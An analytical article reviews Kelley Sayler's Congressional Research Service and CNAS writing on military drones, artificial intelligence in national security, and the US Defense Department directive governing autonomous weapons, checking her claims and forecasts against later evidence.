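# Kelley Sayler's reports to Congress on artificial intelligence and national security

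## Who Kelley Sayler is and what a CRS analyst does

Kelley M. Sayler writes about military technology for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does nonpartisan research for the committees and members of the US Congress. Her subjects include artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles and deep fakes (realistic AI forgeries of photos, audio or video). She updated the CRS report "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" and writes the CRS primer on Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Before CRS she worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, where she wrote mostly about drones and argued for particular policies.

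### Career

According to her bylines, Sayler was a research associate at the think tank CNAS in April 2015 and an associate fellow by June. CNAS's staff page, *Kelley Sayler*, now lists her as a former fellow and includes no publications after 2016.

She next appears in January 2020, at a field hearing in Arlington, Texas, as "Analyst in Advanced Technology and Global Security" at CRS. The hearing was held by the US Helsinki Commission, a body of legislators and officials that monitors European security and human rights commitments. Its transcript, the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *AI, UAVs, Hypersonics, and Autonomous Systems* (2021), also mentions earlier service in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. So she moved to CRS between 2016 and January 2020. She was still an analyst in February 2024, when CRS issued her *Emerging Military Technologies* (2024). By March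 2026 her title was "Specialist in Advanced Technology and Global Security".

### How CRS works

CRS is part of the Library of Congress. In the notice at the end of its documents, it calls itself "nonpartisan shared staff" and says that it operates "solely at the behest of and under the direction of Congress". Representative Marc Veasey, who chaired the Arlington hearing, told the audience that members depend on CRS for expertise on almost anything that comes before them.

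Sayler publishes in three formats at the Congressional Research Service (CRS). A Report is a long study, such as *Emerging Military Technologies*. An In Focus covers one subject in two pages. One example is the *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. An Insight is a short note on a current event, such as *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), about the Department of Defense (DOD) and the AI company Anthropic. CRS revises its papers without changing their document numbers, so quotations should include the date. The primer had reached version 15 by March 2026, and the Insight was on version 3 less than two months after the presidential order it opens with.

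For decades CRS wrote only for Congress, and outsiders got its reports when a congressional office shared them. A March 2018 appropriations law required the Library of Congress to put them online. As US government works, the reports are not copyrighted, except for any third-party material they contain. Independent websites can therefore repost them in full, and some do.

The law that governs CRS requires it to work without partisan bias. In practice, an analyst may explain how a weapon works, report what officials and outside experts think, and list what Congress could do about it, but may not tell Congress which option to choose. At the Arlington hearing, for example, Veasey asked whether the United States was falling behind in hypersonic weapons, and Sayler answered that it depended on the metric. Russia said it had already fielded one and the United States was two or three years away,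 but the American designs carried no nuclear warhead and so had to be more precise. She then gave the "range of opinion" on whether such missiles would destabilise a crisis and explained the reasoning on each side, without endorsing either.

Later, Representative Ron Wright asked all three witnesses which technology frightened them most. The law professor Chris Jenks named constant surveillance. The historian William Inboden agreed and added weapons outside all human control. Sayler said she would "hesitate to say that any specific technology is inherently bad", and that the outcome depended on how the technology was used and on policy.

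Her answer was careful but not completely neutral. She had told the same hearing that, on one view, autonomous weapons would be "inherently indiscriminate", and anyone who holds that view thinks the fault does lie in the technology. The way even a nonpartisan analyst frames a question can favour one side.

### The 2015 drone study

She had no such restraint at CNAS. In June 2015 the think tank published Sayler's *A World of Proliferated Drones*, a primer for national security professionals. Much of the existing literature dealt with high-end military aircraft. Sayler wanted to cover all uncrewed aircraft, including quadcopters sold in electronics shops, so she sorted drones into four classes based on how accessible they are to a given actor and what technology base and infrastructure it takes to build or operate them.

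| Class | Who can get one | Payload | Range | Time in the air | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Anyone with up to a few thousand dollars | A few kilograms at most | Up to a few kilometres | About 15 minutes | DJI Phantom |
| Midsize military and commercial | States, companies, well-organised armed groups | Up to a couple of hundred kilograms | Up to a couple of hundred kilometres | One hour to a few hours | ScanEagle, Ababil |
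| Large military-specific | Militaries with substantial infrastructure | Over 1,000 kilograms | Several hundred to a few thousand kilometres | Up to 24 hours or more | Heron, Global Hawk |
| Stealth combat | Only countries that build their own | Not given | Not given | 5 to 24 hours | RQ-170, Taranis |

Sayler says in a note that the classes are a convenience and that real drones form a continuum. During the 2006 Lebanon war, for example, the armed group Hezbollah sent midsize drones carrying a total of 27 kilograms of explosives and projectiles towards cities, and a drone used this way is hard to distinguish from a small missile.

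A drone's range also depends on its communications link, as well as its airframe. A ground station can communicate directly with a drone only within line of sight, which extends 200 to 300 kilometres. If a second drone flies between them as a relay, the first can go another 400 to 500 kilometres. A country with no communications satellites could therefore send a large drone deep into a neighbour's territory.

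Her main figures come from data that the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Matthew Fuhrmann collected. Over 90 states and non-state groups operated drones, and at least 30 countries had armed drones or were developing them, though only 10 of those 30 already had them. The capabilities of these armed drones varied widely. An American Reaper could carry up to 14 Hellfire missiles at 50,000 feet, while Nigeria's Chinese-made CH-3 reportedly carried two missiles and flew no higher than 20,000 feet. Few armed drones were exported, but the number was growing. They made up none of the 813 drones transferred between 1985 and 2004, 5 of 317 in the next five years, and 11 of 428 from 2010 to 2014.

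Sayler argued that the cheapest class, rather than the big armed aircraft, "perhaps" had the greatest near-term potential for "overmatch" against the United States. Overmatch is a military term for an advantage that the other side cannot readily counter.

Sayler begins by arguing that anyone can buy a hobby drone, and that one built from parts has no identifying marks and no factory software to keep it out of forbidden airspace. Such drones are also small and fly low, so radar rarely detects them. Jamming the radio link or the GPS signal works only if the defender suspects that a drone is nearby, and it would stop working once drones could navigate without GPS.

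She then compared hobby drones carrying explosives to improvised explosive devices, the crude roadside bombs that killed thousands of Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan. Unlike a roadside bomb, an armed drone could be used to seek out soldiers. It could end more than half a century in which US ground troops "have not had to fear attacks from the air". Large numbers of cheap drones might also overwhelm the defences of ships and bases, or temporarily close a small area of airspace to US aircraft.

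Some evidence supported this in 2015. Ukraine's army was already flying modified DJI Phantoms against Russian-backed rebels, and the Islamic State had reportedly used a Phantom for surveillance. But the stronger claim, that even an individual could achieve overmatch against the United States, was a forecast.

### How the forecast has held up

Ten years later two CNAS researchers went over the same ground with a war record to look at. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, write that cheap drones have ended the decades in which US forces enjoyed air dominance and a near monopoly on precision strike. That is very close to what Sayler predicted. (It comes from the same think tank, so it is not a fully independent check.)

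The change reached US troops in October 2023. Iranian-backed militias sent two drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq on the 17th, and one got through and injured several Americans. Another hit the al-Tanf garrison in Syria the next day. On the 19th the destroyer USS Carney fought for ten hours after the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, launched drones at Israel. Most of the weapons failed to get through, but the attacks continued. Pettyjohn and Campbell say the attacks injured troops, wore down readiness and depleted stocks of interceptors. In June 2025 the United States diverted anti-drone rockets meant for Ukraine to its own forces in the Middle East.

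Her account of why small drones are hard to stop has also held up. Air defence radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying jets and are poor at detecting small, slow aircraft. Sayler wrote that defenders might have to find drones by eye or ear, and Ukraine now tracks Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones with microphones on mobile phone towers.

She was less accurate about which drones would be used. The weapons that hit US bases were Iranian one-way attack drones, which can strike from hundreds of miles away. Iran supplied them to its allies, and no hobbyist could have stockpiled them. They come closest to her midsize class, though they fly farther than that class allows. She did expect more "kamikaze" missions by explosive-carrying drones in that class, and she noted that Iran was giving drones to armed groups.

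The better evidence that hobby drones matter in war comes from Ukraine, where the U.S. Helsinki Commission says cheap consumer-grade technology has had an outsized effect. Pettyjohn and Campbell call drones essential weapons on the front lines there, though the soldiers facing them are Ukrainian and Russian.

As of 2025, drone swarms have not overmatched US defences. US forces shot down most of the drones and missiles that came at them in the Middle East, though this was costly. Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan to massed Chinese drones. Their analysis leaves out the defence of US territory, so it cannot settle Sayler's worry about a terrorist with a home-built drone.

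### Other work at CNAS

Two months before the drone study, she helped write a four-page primer for diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) briefly cover moral arguments on both sides. Such weapons might be more precise than soldiers and commit no crimes of passion. They might also lead to more killing by making it feel like nobody's responsibility. Sayler and her co-authors respond more bluntly to the claim that death by machine violates human dignity, arguing that the law of war gives combatants no right to a dignified death.

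They wanted the diplomats to discuss stability between rival states. Their analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had planned and the US stock market quickly lost nearly 10 per cent of its value. Markets recovered and brought in automatic trading halts. Autonomous weapons facing each other in a crisis could escalate just as unexpectedly, so they suggested "human circuit breakers" and recommended studying the problem more closely, perhaps through a working group.

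A year later, she made her most specific policy proposal in *The Promise of Unmanned Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Sayler, 2016). The paper begins with the limited range of fighters on US aircraft carriers, which could fly about 600 nautical miles into combat without refuelling. China's DF-21D anti-ship missile could reach about 810 nautical miles, and the newer DF-26 at least 1,620, so a carrier had to come within range of these missiles to use its fighters. Stealthy drones with longer range were one solution, and she wanted allies to have them too.

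US export policy set a "strong presumption of denial" for advanced drones. Sayler argued that Washington should align its limits on armed and stealthy drones with those on comparable crewed aircraft. At a minimum, countries in the F-35 stealth fighter programme (she lists Australia, Japan and South Korea) should be able to buy stealthy drones. Countries that operate older US fighters, a group that also includes Taiwan, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia, should be able to buy armed drones without stealth. This seems reasonable, since Washington already trusts these countries with the fighters.

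The law professor Kenneth Anderson welcomed the paper and its "striking policy recommendations" in *Strategic Effects of Proliferating Military UAVs in the Asia Pacific Region* (2016). But Sayler says little about the reason for the limits, which is the fear of where such weapons will end up and what conflicts they might start. Her 2015 study partly addresses this, concluding that preventing the spread of armed drones "is impossible". The Government of Japan, a likely customer, funded the project, though CNAS says that the views are the author's own.

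Her bluntest piece is *The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1* (2016), an article she wrote with Paul Scharre for Defense One. The Air Force planned to fly its new stealth bomber with a crew and add an uncrewed option later. Sayler and Scharre called the delay "a grave mistake". They argued that with no pilots to get tired, a B-21 refuelled in the air could stay up for days, waiting near enemy territory for a mobile missile launcher to appear. They thought the extra cost would be small because autopilots already did much of the flying, and they blamed the delay mainly on "cultural resistance" inside the Air Force. They wanted pilots in other aircraft to command the mission and make the combat decisions. The B-21 entered flight testing with a crew, according to National Security Journal's *The New B-21 Raider Stealth Bomber Has A Message*, and the uncrewed version is still only a topic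 of debate in Washington.

Nothing in her CRS work reads like that article. On autonomous weapons, where she has written in both roles, the 2015 primer for diplomats ends with "Recommendations", while the 2026 primer for Congress ends with "Potential Questions for Congress". One of those questions is to what extent, "if at all", the United States should slow or accelerate its own development of these weapons. The Anthropic Insight sets out actions Congress may take "should Congress decide that more oversight is needed", such as writing DOD's own weapons rules into law or restricting funds, but Sayler does not say whether more oversight is needed.

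## "Artificial Intelligence and National Security": the main report

Sayler took over the CRS report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* from Daniel Hoadley, who was at CRS on an Air Force fellowship, and Nathan Lucas, who managed a research section there. They wrote the first version, dated 26 April 2018 (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018). Sayler's name replaced theirs in January 2019, and the version from that November lists no other author (Sayler, 2019). The tenth and latest version is dated 10 November 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). A note in it credits Hoadley with the original and Sayler with the updates, but does not mention Lucas.

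### What Sayler changed

Sayler's first update was close to a rewrite. A page of tracked changes for the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) shows that the update added passages on deep fakes, biased training data and the shortage of AI staff. It also removed a ten-level scale of machine autonomy and references to a poker-playing program and a Tesla crash.

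Some of the changes fixed errors. In 2018, Hoadley and Lucas had written that DOD had delayed lethal autonomous weapons "indefinitely on moral grounds". Sayler wrote instead that the US military had no such weapons and that no law stopped it from developing them. Hoadley and Lucas had also written that the Chinese government would put over $150 billion into AI by 2030. Sayler's version says that China aimed for its core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan, about $21.7 billion, in 2020. The earlier figure probably came from mistaking yuan for dollars and the industry's value for government spending.

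She also cut a remark that "broad regulation of AI may not be appropriate", the kind of opinion CRS analysts are not supposed to express.

### Defining AI

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI, and for a long time the US government had none either. The NDAA (the yearly defence policy law) for fiscal year 2019 gave five descriptions of AI for the purposes of the act. They include a system that learns from data, one "designed to think or act like a human", and a set of techniques for approximating a cognitive task. The law also required DOD to produce a definition by 13 August 2019, but fifteen months after that deadline Sayler reported that there was still no official one.

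DOD's inspector general found that each armed service used its own definition of AI, and that people within a single service sometimes disagreed. As a result, the services reported different kinds of projects to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office meant to coordinate them.

In February 2024 Sayler again wrote that the government "has no official definition" of AI. But a law passed in January 2021 had defined it, in 15 U.S.C. 9401, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. Other laws use other definitions, so she was right if "official" means one definition for the whole government, but a reader could easily conclude that Congress had never defined AI. She also said policymakers generally use "AI" to mean a computer system "capable of human-level cognition", which would exclude most of the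 military software she goes on to describe.

Both reports separate narrow AI, which handles specific tasks, from general AI, which would match humans across a broad range of them. All existing systems in 2020 were narrow, and the November 2020 version said experts "generally agree" that general AI was "many decades" away. That sentence dates from 2018, when its footnote cited a White House report from October 2016, so the 2020 version presented a four-year-old consensus as current. Someone had also inserted another reference above the footnote, so its "Ibid." now points to the wrong document. In 2024 Sayler wrote that general AI "may never" exist and referred readers to a 2014 book for the range of expert opinion.

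The estimate of "many decades" has aged badly. A single commercial model can now write software, translate documents and prove new theorems. People still argue about whether this counts as general AI, but it clearly isn't narrow AI, which Sayler defined in 2024 as systems that can do "only the specific task that they were trained to perform". That definition was already out of date, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. CRS has since adopted newer vocabulary. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) uses IBM's definition of agentic AI as a system that can accomplish a goal with limited supervision.

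### Seven military uses

Hoadley and Lucas listed six uses for military AI, and Sayler added a seventh, deep fakes and other information operations. Intelligence comes first because it produces so much data. DOD had over 11,000 drones, which recorded far more video than its analysts could review, so Project Maven used AI to search the video for hostile activity. The CIA alone had around 140 AI projects.

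In logistics, the Air Force was testing software that reads an aircraft's sensors and predicts when a part needs attention. Army analysts were saving about $100 million a year by studying 10 per cent of the Army's shipping requests, and the Army hoped IBM's Watson could study all of them. In cyber defence, older tools look for known malicious code, which a hacker can disguise with small edits, while AI tools look for unusual behaviour across a network.

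AI could also steer vehicles. Some analysts estimate that Sea Hunter, an uncrewed submarine-hunting ship, costs about $20,000 a day to run, compared with $700,000 for a destroyer, though a destroyer does much more. The other two uses are command and control, where AI would merge data from many sensors into one picture, and lethal autonomous weapons.

Much of this was still being tested in 2020, but the more routine uses have since been adopted. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Kristy Kamarck and Ebrima M'Bai (June 2026), lists predictive maintenance, intelligence analysis and planning support among DOD's uses of AI.

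### Four obstacles to adoption

During the Cold War, the government developed major military technologies first and companies adapted them later. With AI, companies develop the technology first and the government adapts it, which creates problems that Sayler sorted into technology, process, personnel and culture.

Commercial AI often needs reworking for military use. A self-driving car relies on good maps and a steady GPS signal, but a military vehicle may have to cross rough, poorly mapped country while an enemy jams its GPS.

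The report's best-known numbers concern how long development takes. A 2017 internal study found that DOD took an average of 91 months to get from comparing possible systems to having one ready for initial use, while commercial developers deliver software in six to nine months. DOD is slower, but the comparison is loose because the first figure covers defence systems in general and the second covers only software. DOD can also move faster when it wants to. It set up Project Maven in April 2017 and had a prototype in combat by December.

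The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also asked 12 companies why they chose not to work with DOD. All 12 cited the complexity of its buying process. Because the auditors picked companies that had already stayed away, the answers show what deters such firms but not how many firms are deterred. Companies also feared losing control of their intellectual property.

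DOD has trouble attracting technologists because it pays less than the technology industry and many of them think they can change more from outside government. One remedy was the Defense Digital Service, which hired technologists for a year or two at a time. The service and the JAIC have since become part of a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The cultural problem exists in both technology companies and DOD. Google's employees persuaded it to leave Project Maven in 2018, and in one survey nearly 80 per cent of Silicon Valley leaders called relations with DOD poor or very poor. Inside the department, Maven's staff met resistance from people whose routines the software disrupted without obvious benefit. The ethical objections remain, as DOD's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 showed.

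### China and Russia

The 2020 version describes China as "by far" the closest competitor to the United States. The Chinese government can steer companies, universities and the military together, and the country has cheap labour to label training data. Chinese investors put an estimated $1.3 billion into US AI companies between 2010 and 2017, which may have given them lawful access to useful technology.

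There are also reasons to doubt China's strength in AI. Favoured institutes get too much of its research money, its data scientists had less experience than American ones, and its papers ranked 34th in the world by citations. Chinese commanders used to central control might also distrust a machine's advice. Most of this evidence dates from 2017 or earlier, and much of it comes from one CNAS study by Elsa Kania, so it can't settle where China stands now.

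Russia was well behind in AI. It wanted 30 per cent of its military equipment to be robotic by 2025, but its military spending fell by 20 per cent in 2017 and none of its companies made a list of the world's top 100 AI start-ups. Some analysts thought this hardly mattered, since Russia had caused plenty of disruption online without ever leading in internet technology.

One of Sayler's edits is questionable. Hoadley and Lucas had said that China might have fewer moral qualms about autonomous weapons, and that some Russian officers and arms makers had reservations about trusting AI in battle. Congressional Research Service records show that Sayler broadened the claim about China to cover US "competitors" and military AI in general, and removed the mention of Russian reservations. These changes make the rivals look more alike, and more reckless, than the original evidence did.

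### How military AI could go wrong

AI can take over dull or dangerous jobs, react faster than people and work without rest. It could also let a swarm of cheap drones overwhelm an expensive fighter. But it makes mistakes that no person would make.

In the report's main example, researchers added a faint distortion to a picture of a panda that an AI system had labelled correctly. The two pictures look identical to a human, but the system labelled the altered one a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence.

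The researchers calculated the distortion, though CRS calls it "random" and Sayler repeated this in 2024. They worked out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the system away from the right answer, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. Random specks of the same strength would probably have had no effect. The panda example is therefore good evidence that an enemy could make AI fail, but weak evidence that AI fails by accident.

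Two other experiments support this. One team, which had access to a vehicle's software and its training data, put tape on a stop sign and made the software read it as a speed limit sign. A team at MIT got a system to mistake a picture of machine guns for a helicopter without access to either its software or its training data.

The same passage has contained another error since 2018. It says that image recognition passed human performance in 2010, and cites the 2017 AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics. But 2010 was the first year of ImageNet, the contest usually used for this comparison, and that year's winning program got more than a quarter of the pictures wrong, even with five guesses at each. Programs did not beat the human error rate of about 5 per cent until 2015.

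A mistake shared by many systems may matter more than a single system's mistake. People tend to make different mistakes at different times, but copies of one program have the same flaws, so a whole fleet could misread the same object at the same moment.

Opaque reasoning makes such flaws hard to find in advance. Researchers found that a program for spotting curtains looked for a bed, because most of the curtains in its training pictures hung in bedrooms. The program could score well in a test and then fail to spot curtains in an office. Military testers need an audit trail to certify that a system meets its standards, and these programs don't provide one. Dawn Meyerriecks, a CIA official, said, "Until AI can show me its homework, it's not a decision quality product." Today's language models will give reasons when asked, but the reasons may not match how they reached the answer.

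Speed is another risk, because commanders could lose control of the fighting if machines on both sides act faster than people can decide. A country that expects the faster side to win also has a reason to strike first, and unpredictable systems operating close together could start a fight that nobody ordered. Sayler had made a similar argument at CNAS, using the 2010 stock market crash as an analogy. The argument still rests on theory and analogy, with no wartime case to support it.

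### Three scenarios for combat

Hoadley and Lucas ended with three views of how much AI will change war, and Sayler kept them.

On the minimal view, AI's safety problems may never be solved, or progress may stall as it did in earlier "AI winters". Some experts thought the family of algorithms then in use would reach its limit in about ten years. That period is nearly over, and there is no sign of a plateau. Armed forces also tend to resist change in peacetime, and overhyped systems could make soldiers reluctant to use the technology. Even so, CRS found it hard to name an expert who thought AI would be unimportant in the long run.

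The evolutionary view is that AI will make existing weapons and staff work faster while people stay in charge. War involves human choices that no machine can reliably predict. Rivals can also buy much of the same commercial technology, so any advantage may be brief.

Those who expect a revolution think that whoever gathers and uses information fastest will win. They expect people to set strategy while machines run the battle, and large numbers of cheap systems to replace a few expensive ones. Some predict near-perfect coordination, while others fear the loss of control described above.

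The categories are not clearly separated. One study classed as "evolutionary" predicts "sharp discontinuities in the conduct of warfare", which seems closer to a revolutionary effect. It is also unclear how many experts hold each view. In 2018 CRS wrote that "a larger number" expected at least an evolutionary effect than expected a minimal one. From 2019 it wrote that "most" expected at least an evolutionary effect. It cites no survey for either claim.

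So far, DOD's account fits the evolutionary view best. Kamarck and M'Bai write that its leaders describe AI as a way to improve speed and decisions rather than to replace human judgment. Congressional Research Service staff found no DOD statement that it plans to shrink the armed forces because of AI. The war in Ukraine gives some support to the revolutionary view's claim about large numbers of cheap systems, although cheap hardware probably contributed more than AI.

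### What the spending figures count

The 2020 version says that DOD's unclassified AI investments grew from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that investment rose fourfold in five years.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Just over $600 million | AI contracts, from a report by the company Govini |
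| 2017 | Over $800 million | AI contracts |
| 2021 | $2.5 billion | Budget request, including autonomy |
| 2024 | About $1.8 billion | Unclassified AI investments |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | Budget request for "AI-related investments" |

The $600 million figure for 2016 counts contracts, while the $2.5 billion figure for 2021 is a request to Congress and includes autonomy. Some of the apparent growth may come from a wider definition. The fall to $1.8 billion in 2024 may be just as misleading if that figure excludes autonomy. Sayler compared the 2024 figure with 2016's and did not mention 2021's.

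The request for 2027 is more than 30 times the 2024 figure. DOD is clearly asking for much more money, but "AI-related" could cover many things, so the figures don't necessarily show a thirtyfold increase in the same activity.

Sayler warned that AI had no budget line of its own and that its funding was scattered across general research programmes and larger weapons. She added that a separate line might not help much, because it could give "a false precision" to spending that is hard to measure.

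### How others have used the report

People outside Congress have used the report mainly as a source of facts. On its *Emerging Technology* page, the Federation of American Scientists announced the 2018 original as a survey of the field. It later highlighted the CIA's 140 projects from the November 2019 update. The National Security Archive at George Washington University keeps a copy of the 2020 version.

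*Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI*, a column on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, opens with the rise in spending from $600 million to a proposed $2.5 billion. The opening leaves out the warning that the second figure includes autonomy. Sayler's 2024 report still refers readers to "Artificial Intelligence and National Security" for more about AI, although she had last updated it more than three years earlier.

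## The primer on US policy for autonomous weapons

US policy does not forbid lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), although a number of news reports have said it does. Sayler has corrected this mistake near the top of her *Defense Primer* since the first version in March 2019. DOD may develop and use such weapons as long as it follows Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012. DOD replaced the directive with a revised text in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service version of the primer from 26 March 2026 explains the revised text.

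### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, regardless of their technology. With a semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop"), a person selects the target. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has already chosen. A human-supervised weapon ("on the loop") selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon ("out of the loop") needs no further human action once it is activated.

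Sayler is not quite right that the directive defines LAWS as fully autonomous weapons and contrasts them with supervised ones. The directive, officially titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), has no glossary entry for LAWS. It defines "autonomous weapon system", a wider term that includes supervised weapons and isn't limited to lethal ones. This matters because a supervised weapon can need the same top-level approval as an unsupervised one. Her quotation of the definition is also out of date. It describes the weapon as acting without intervention "by a human operator", the wording she used in 2019, but the 2023 text reads "by an operator".

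The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that isn't a weapon. Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 UN primer with Sayler and Paul Scharre, ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the revision came out. He told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop (2023).

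### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Sayler explains that this refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though news reports often take it to mean that a person must control the weapon by hand. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area, knowing what it will attack and what else is there, may therefore have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

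The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. Sayler quotes an August 2018 US government paper, which explains that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That makes the rule easy to apply to new technology, but it also makes it hard to enforce, since anyone accusing DOD of breaking it would have no fixed standard to cite.

The more concrete requirements concern testing. DOD must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or consult the operator. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, testers must check that its safety features still work. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out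 the mission, but it does not specify those levels.

### Who has to approve

Some weapons also need a senior-level review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development. The weapons need approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research official. This second approval requires test results, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

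Formal development generally starts after a preliminary design review, so a good deal of research can happen before any of these officials has to approve the work. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

According to Sayler, the review applies to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", but she never explains which ones are covered. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
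- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

Every group except the semi-autonomous one may target only equipment, not people. The list also shows that Sayler's phrase is misleading, because a semi-autonomous weapon needs the review only if it can also work autonomously.

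The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in a case of "urgent military need". In 2019 the primer noted that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 directive omits that exception, a change Sayler doesn't discuss. But a separate paragraph of the directive requires a legal review of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that DOD buys or modifies, and the waiver clause doesn't mention that paragraph, so the requirement probably still applies after a waiver.

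### One drone, three settings

Suppose that the Army wants an armed drone to destroy enemy trucks.

| What the person does | Sayler's term | Category in the directive | Senior-level review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the truck | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drone has no autonomous mode |
| Watches the drone pick trucks and can abort | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
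| Nothing after launch | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

If an operator picks the truck, the drone still goes through ordinary testing and legal review, and officials must document why it is exempt from senior review. The operator may also pick a group of targets, such as a particular convoy. "Any truck of this model" is too broad to count as a group, so a drone given that instruction is autonomous.

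Surprisingly, the drone with an abort button still has to go through the review, even with a person ready to stop it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons are for defence. It would be exempt if it only circled over an occupied US base and shot down incoming drones during a sudden attack, but not if it also fired at the soldiers launching them.

The drone that needs no operator after launch must get the same two approvals, even if the Army makes it by updating the software of the drone whose operator picks the truck, because the directive covers modifications of existing weapons. DOD's ethical principles for AI also require a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But the main military reason for wanting LAWS is that they could work where the enemy is jamming communications. A drone out of radio contact would presumably have to deactivate itself, and the directive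 does not explain how it would detect its own misbehavior.

### What changed in 2023

In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls the revision its first major update. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for deciding which weapons need the senior-level review and a working group to advise the reviewers. It also changed who the reviewers are. Under the old rules, as Sayler described them in 2019, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took part rather than the vice chairman, and either the under secretary for acquisition or the one for research could approve at each stage.

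Breaking Defense (2023) concluded that the revision turned a vague process into one that officials could follow, without imposing major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, agreed that the policy had not radically changed and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The two largely agree on the facts. A clearer procedure helps if the problem was that programme managers didn't know how to get approval, but it does little to address the objection that DOD shouldn't approve these weapons at all.

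### Does the United States have them?

Sayler's account of whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has changed over the years. In the first Congressional Research Service version, from March 2019, she wrote that the country "does not currently have LAWS in its inventory" and was not developing any. The statement about the inventory remained in the May 2023 version. By January 2025, the wording was that the country "is not known to currently have" them. In March 2026, Sayler wrote only that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether the United States is developing LAWS or has already done so.

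This does not show that the United States has acquired any. The newer wording is safer because an unclassified brief can't rule out a secret programme. But Sayler also changed her questions for Congress. In January 2025 she asked whether the United States should "initiate or accelerate" its development of LAWS. In 2026 she asked whether it should "slow or accelerate" development, which makes sense only if development has started. She also used to ask whether the review process would be good enough "if the United States chooses to develop LAWS", but she has dropped the "if". She seems to no longer assume that there is no programme, though she gives no new evidence for one.

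In 2019 Sayler also reasoned that the United States was not developing LAWS and that "therefore" no weapon had gone through the senior-level review. This doesn't follow because, by her own account, the review also applied to some supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch quotes a more careful line from a 2019 CRS report, that no weapon "is known to have gone through" the review. When campaigners asked DOD about this in January 2023, an official said he couldn't comment on individual systems. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the primer don't address the question.

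### What Congress has asked for

Congress has added three reporting duties, one in each of three successive NDAAs:

| NDAA | What DOD must report |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons, within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | The approval and deployment of LAWS, every year through 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver issued under the directive |

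None of these stops DOD from building anything, but because of them, members of the defence committees may know more about US weapons than Sayler can put in a public document.

The bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The text would write the review process into law, so that DOD could no longer drop it by changing its own policy. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they chose targets. Read literally, these requirements could rule out a drone that nobody can stop after launch. Yet the committee also wants DOD to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has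 proposed to cut by two-thirds.

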